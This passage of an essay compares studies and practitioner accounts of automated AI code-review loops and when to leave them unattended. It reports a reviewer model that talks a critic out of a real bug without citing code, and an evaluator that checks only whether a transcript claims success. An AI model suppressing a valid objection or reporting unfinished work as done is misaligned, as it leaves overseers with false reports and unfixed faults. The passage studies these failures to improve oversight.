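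A reviewer can also approve bad work because another model persuades it to drop an objection. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) designed a loop that does not count agreement reached this way. A reviewer assesses a program and a critic checks the review. The two have up to five exchanges, during which the program stays unchanged. The loop accepts the program only if they agree immediately and find no flaws. If they agree later, the writer has to revise the program, and a new review begins.

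In one example of the problem from their tests, a reviewer approved a code change and the critic raised a real bug. The reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, the critic gave in, and the final review omitted the bug. The rule of approval at first reading would stop a loop from accepting the code at that point. But the writer wouldn't learn of the bug from that review, so the next reviewer would have to find it again.

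Qiu and Gill therefore changed the prompts as well. The critic now had to say whether an objection rested on specific code, and the reviewer had to answer a general concern with code that confirmed or refuted it. On 100 real code changes, this raised the score for matching human reviewers' comments from 0.457 to 0.533. A single reviewer scored 0.495. Qiu and Gill made the change after studying failures on the same benchmark, so the gain may be smaller on new code.

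The original loop solved 87% of 105 programming problems, compared with 77% for one revision based on a single reviewer's comments. That comparison tests the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the acceptance rule contributed. The rule also has a drawback, because an unfounded objection forces a revision of a program that may already be correct.

### When the list of faults grows

Contrast Security's *When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree* describes a loop that ended without agreement. The company, which sells security software, asked an agent to build a safer way for users to change their email address. The agent built it but left the old, unprotected route open, and the security reviewer reported this as a blocking fault.

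The agent first made the old route reject every request that contained an email address, which broke other functions that routinely sent one. It repaired those functions in the next round, but the route was unprotected again. Four reviewers reported this, with seven blocking findings between them. The loop reached its cap after three rounds, with 37 findings and the original fault unfixed. The reviewers agreed about the fault but asked for different remedies: rejecting the request, removing the email address from it, or ignoring the address.

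The growth in findings comes partly from duplicate reports of one fault, so it doesn't mean that the program had 37 separate problems. The case shows that this failure can happen on an ordinary task, but we can't tell how often it does, because Contrast Security says that most of its runs converge without giving figures.

The company recommends handing the work to a person if the number of blocking findings has not fallen between the last two rounds. Under that rule, Calboreanu's audit would have been handed over in round 3, when the total number of defects rose from 8 to 12. If only high-severity defects counted, the handover would have come by round 5, because rounds 4 and 5 each found one. But the audit went on to find many more real defects. A rising count can mean that repairs are failing or that reviewers are searching more thoroughly, so a team should also track whether the same fault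 keeps returning.

### Arguments for and against unattended loops

Osmani, a software developer who typically runs up to five agents at once, is willing to fully delegate a task when its stopping conditions and constraints are clear. Typical examples are writing documentation and checking test coverage. Osmani watches more closely when the work involves authentication, security or finance, and thinks tasks that depend on taste are a poor fit for loops.

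Osmani argues that meeting the condition is not enough, because Claude Code's evaluator checks only whether the transcript satisfies the stated rules. In an earlier essay, Osmani described "done" as "a claim and not a proof". Osmani therefore recommends that a separate agent verify the work and that a person still look at the result.

One near miss shows why a person needs to decide whether the changes an agent has prepared are worth making. Osmani asked an agent to study competing products and prepare changes to fill gaps in Osmani's own. The research looked sound, and Osmani almost published the changes without examining them closely. A closer look showed that they would have made the product much more complicated for little benefit.

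Osmani suggests stopping a stuck loop when the agent is about to run the same command a third time after getting the same result twice. Such repetition is easy to detect, but the rule would miss stuck agents that keep trying new commands, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in ImpasseBench.

Ronacher (2026), also a programmer, is more sceptical in *The Coming Loop* and reports little success with loops for code that has to last. In Ronacher's experience, models respond to each failure by adding a local safeguard instead of changing the design so that the failure can't occur. As a loop repeats this, the program gradually becomes harder to understand while appearing more robust. People who no longer understand the code then need the same kind of model to maintain it.

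Ronacher accepts that loops work very well for translating code into another programming language, performance experiments, security scanning and research. These tasks either transform existing code or produce results that nobody has to maintain for long. Ronacher also expects loops to spread whatever their faults, because attackers will run them continuously and defenders will need them to keep up.

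The two developers disagree about what makes a task safe to delegate. Osmani looks mainly for a clear goal and a reliable way to verify it. Ronacher gives more weight to how long people will have to live with the result, and notes that even an imprecise signal from a model can guide a useful experiment. A program can pass every test and still be hard to maintain, so passing tests can't settle the disagreement. Both writers argue from their own projects and give no measurements. A fair comparison would need to follow code from attended and unattended loops for months and record how much work later changes took.
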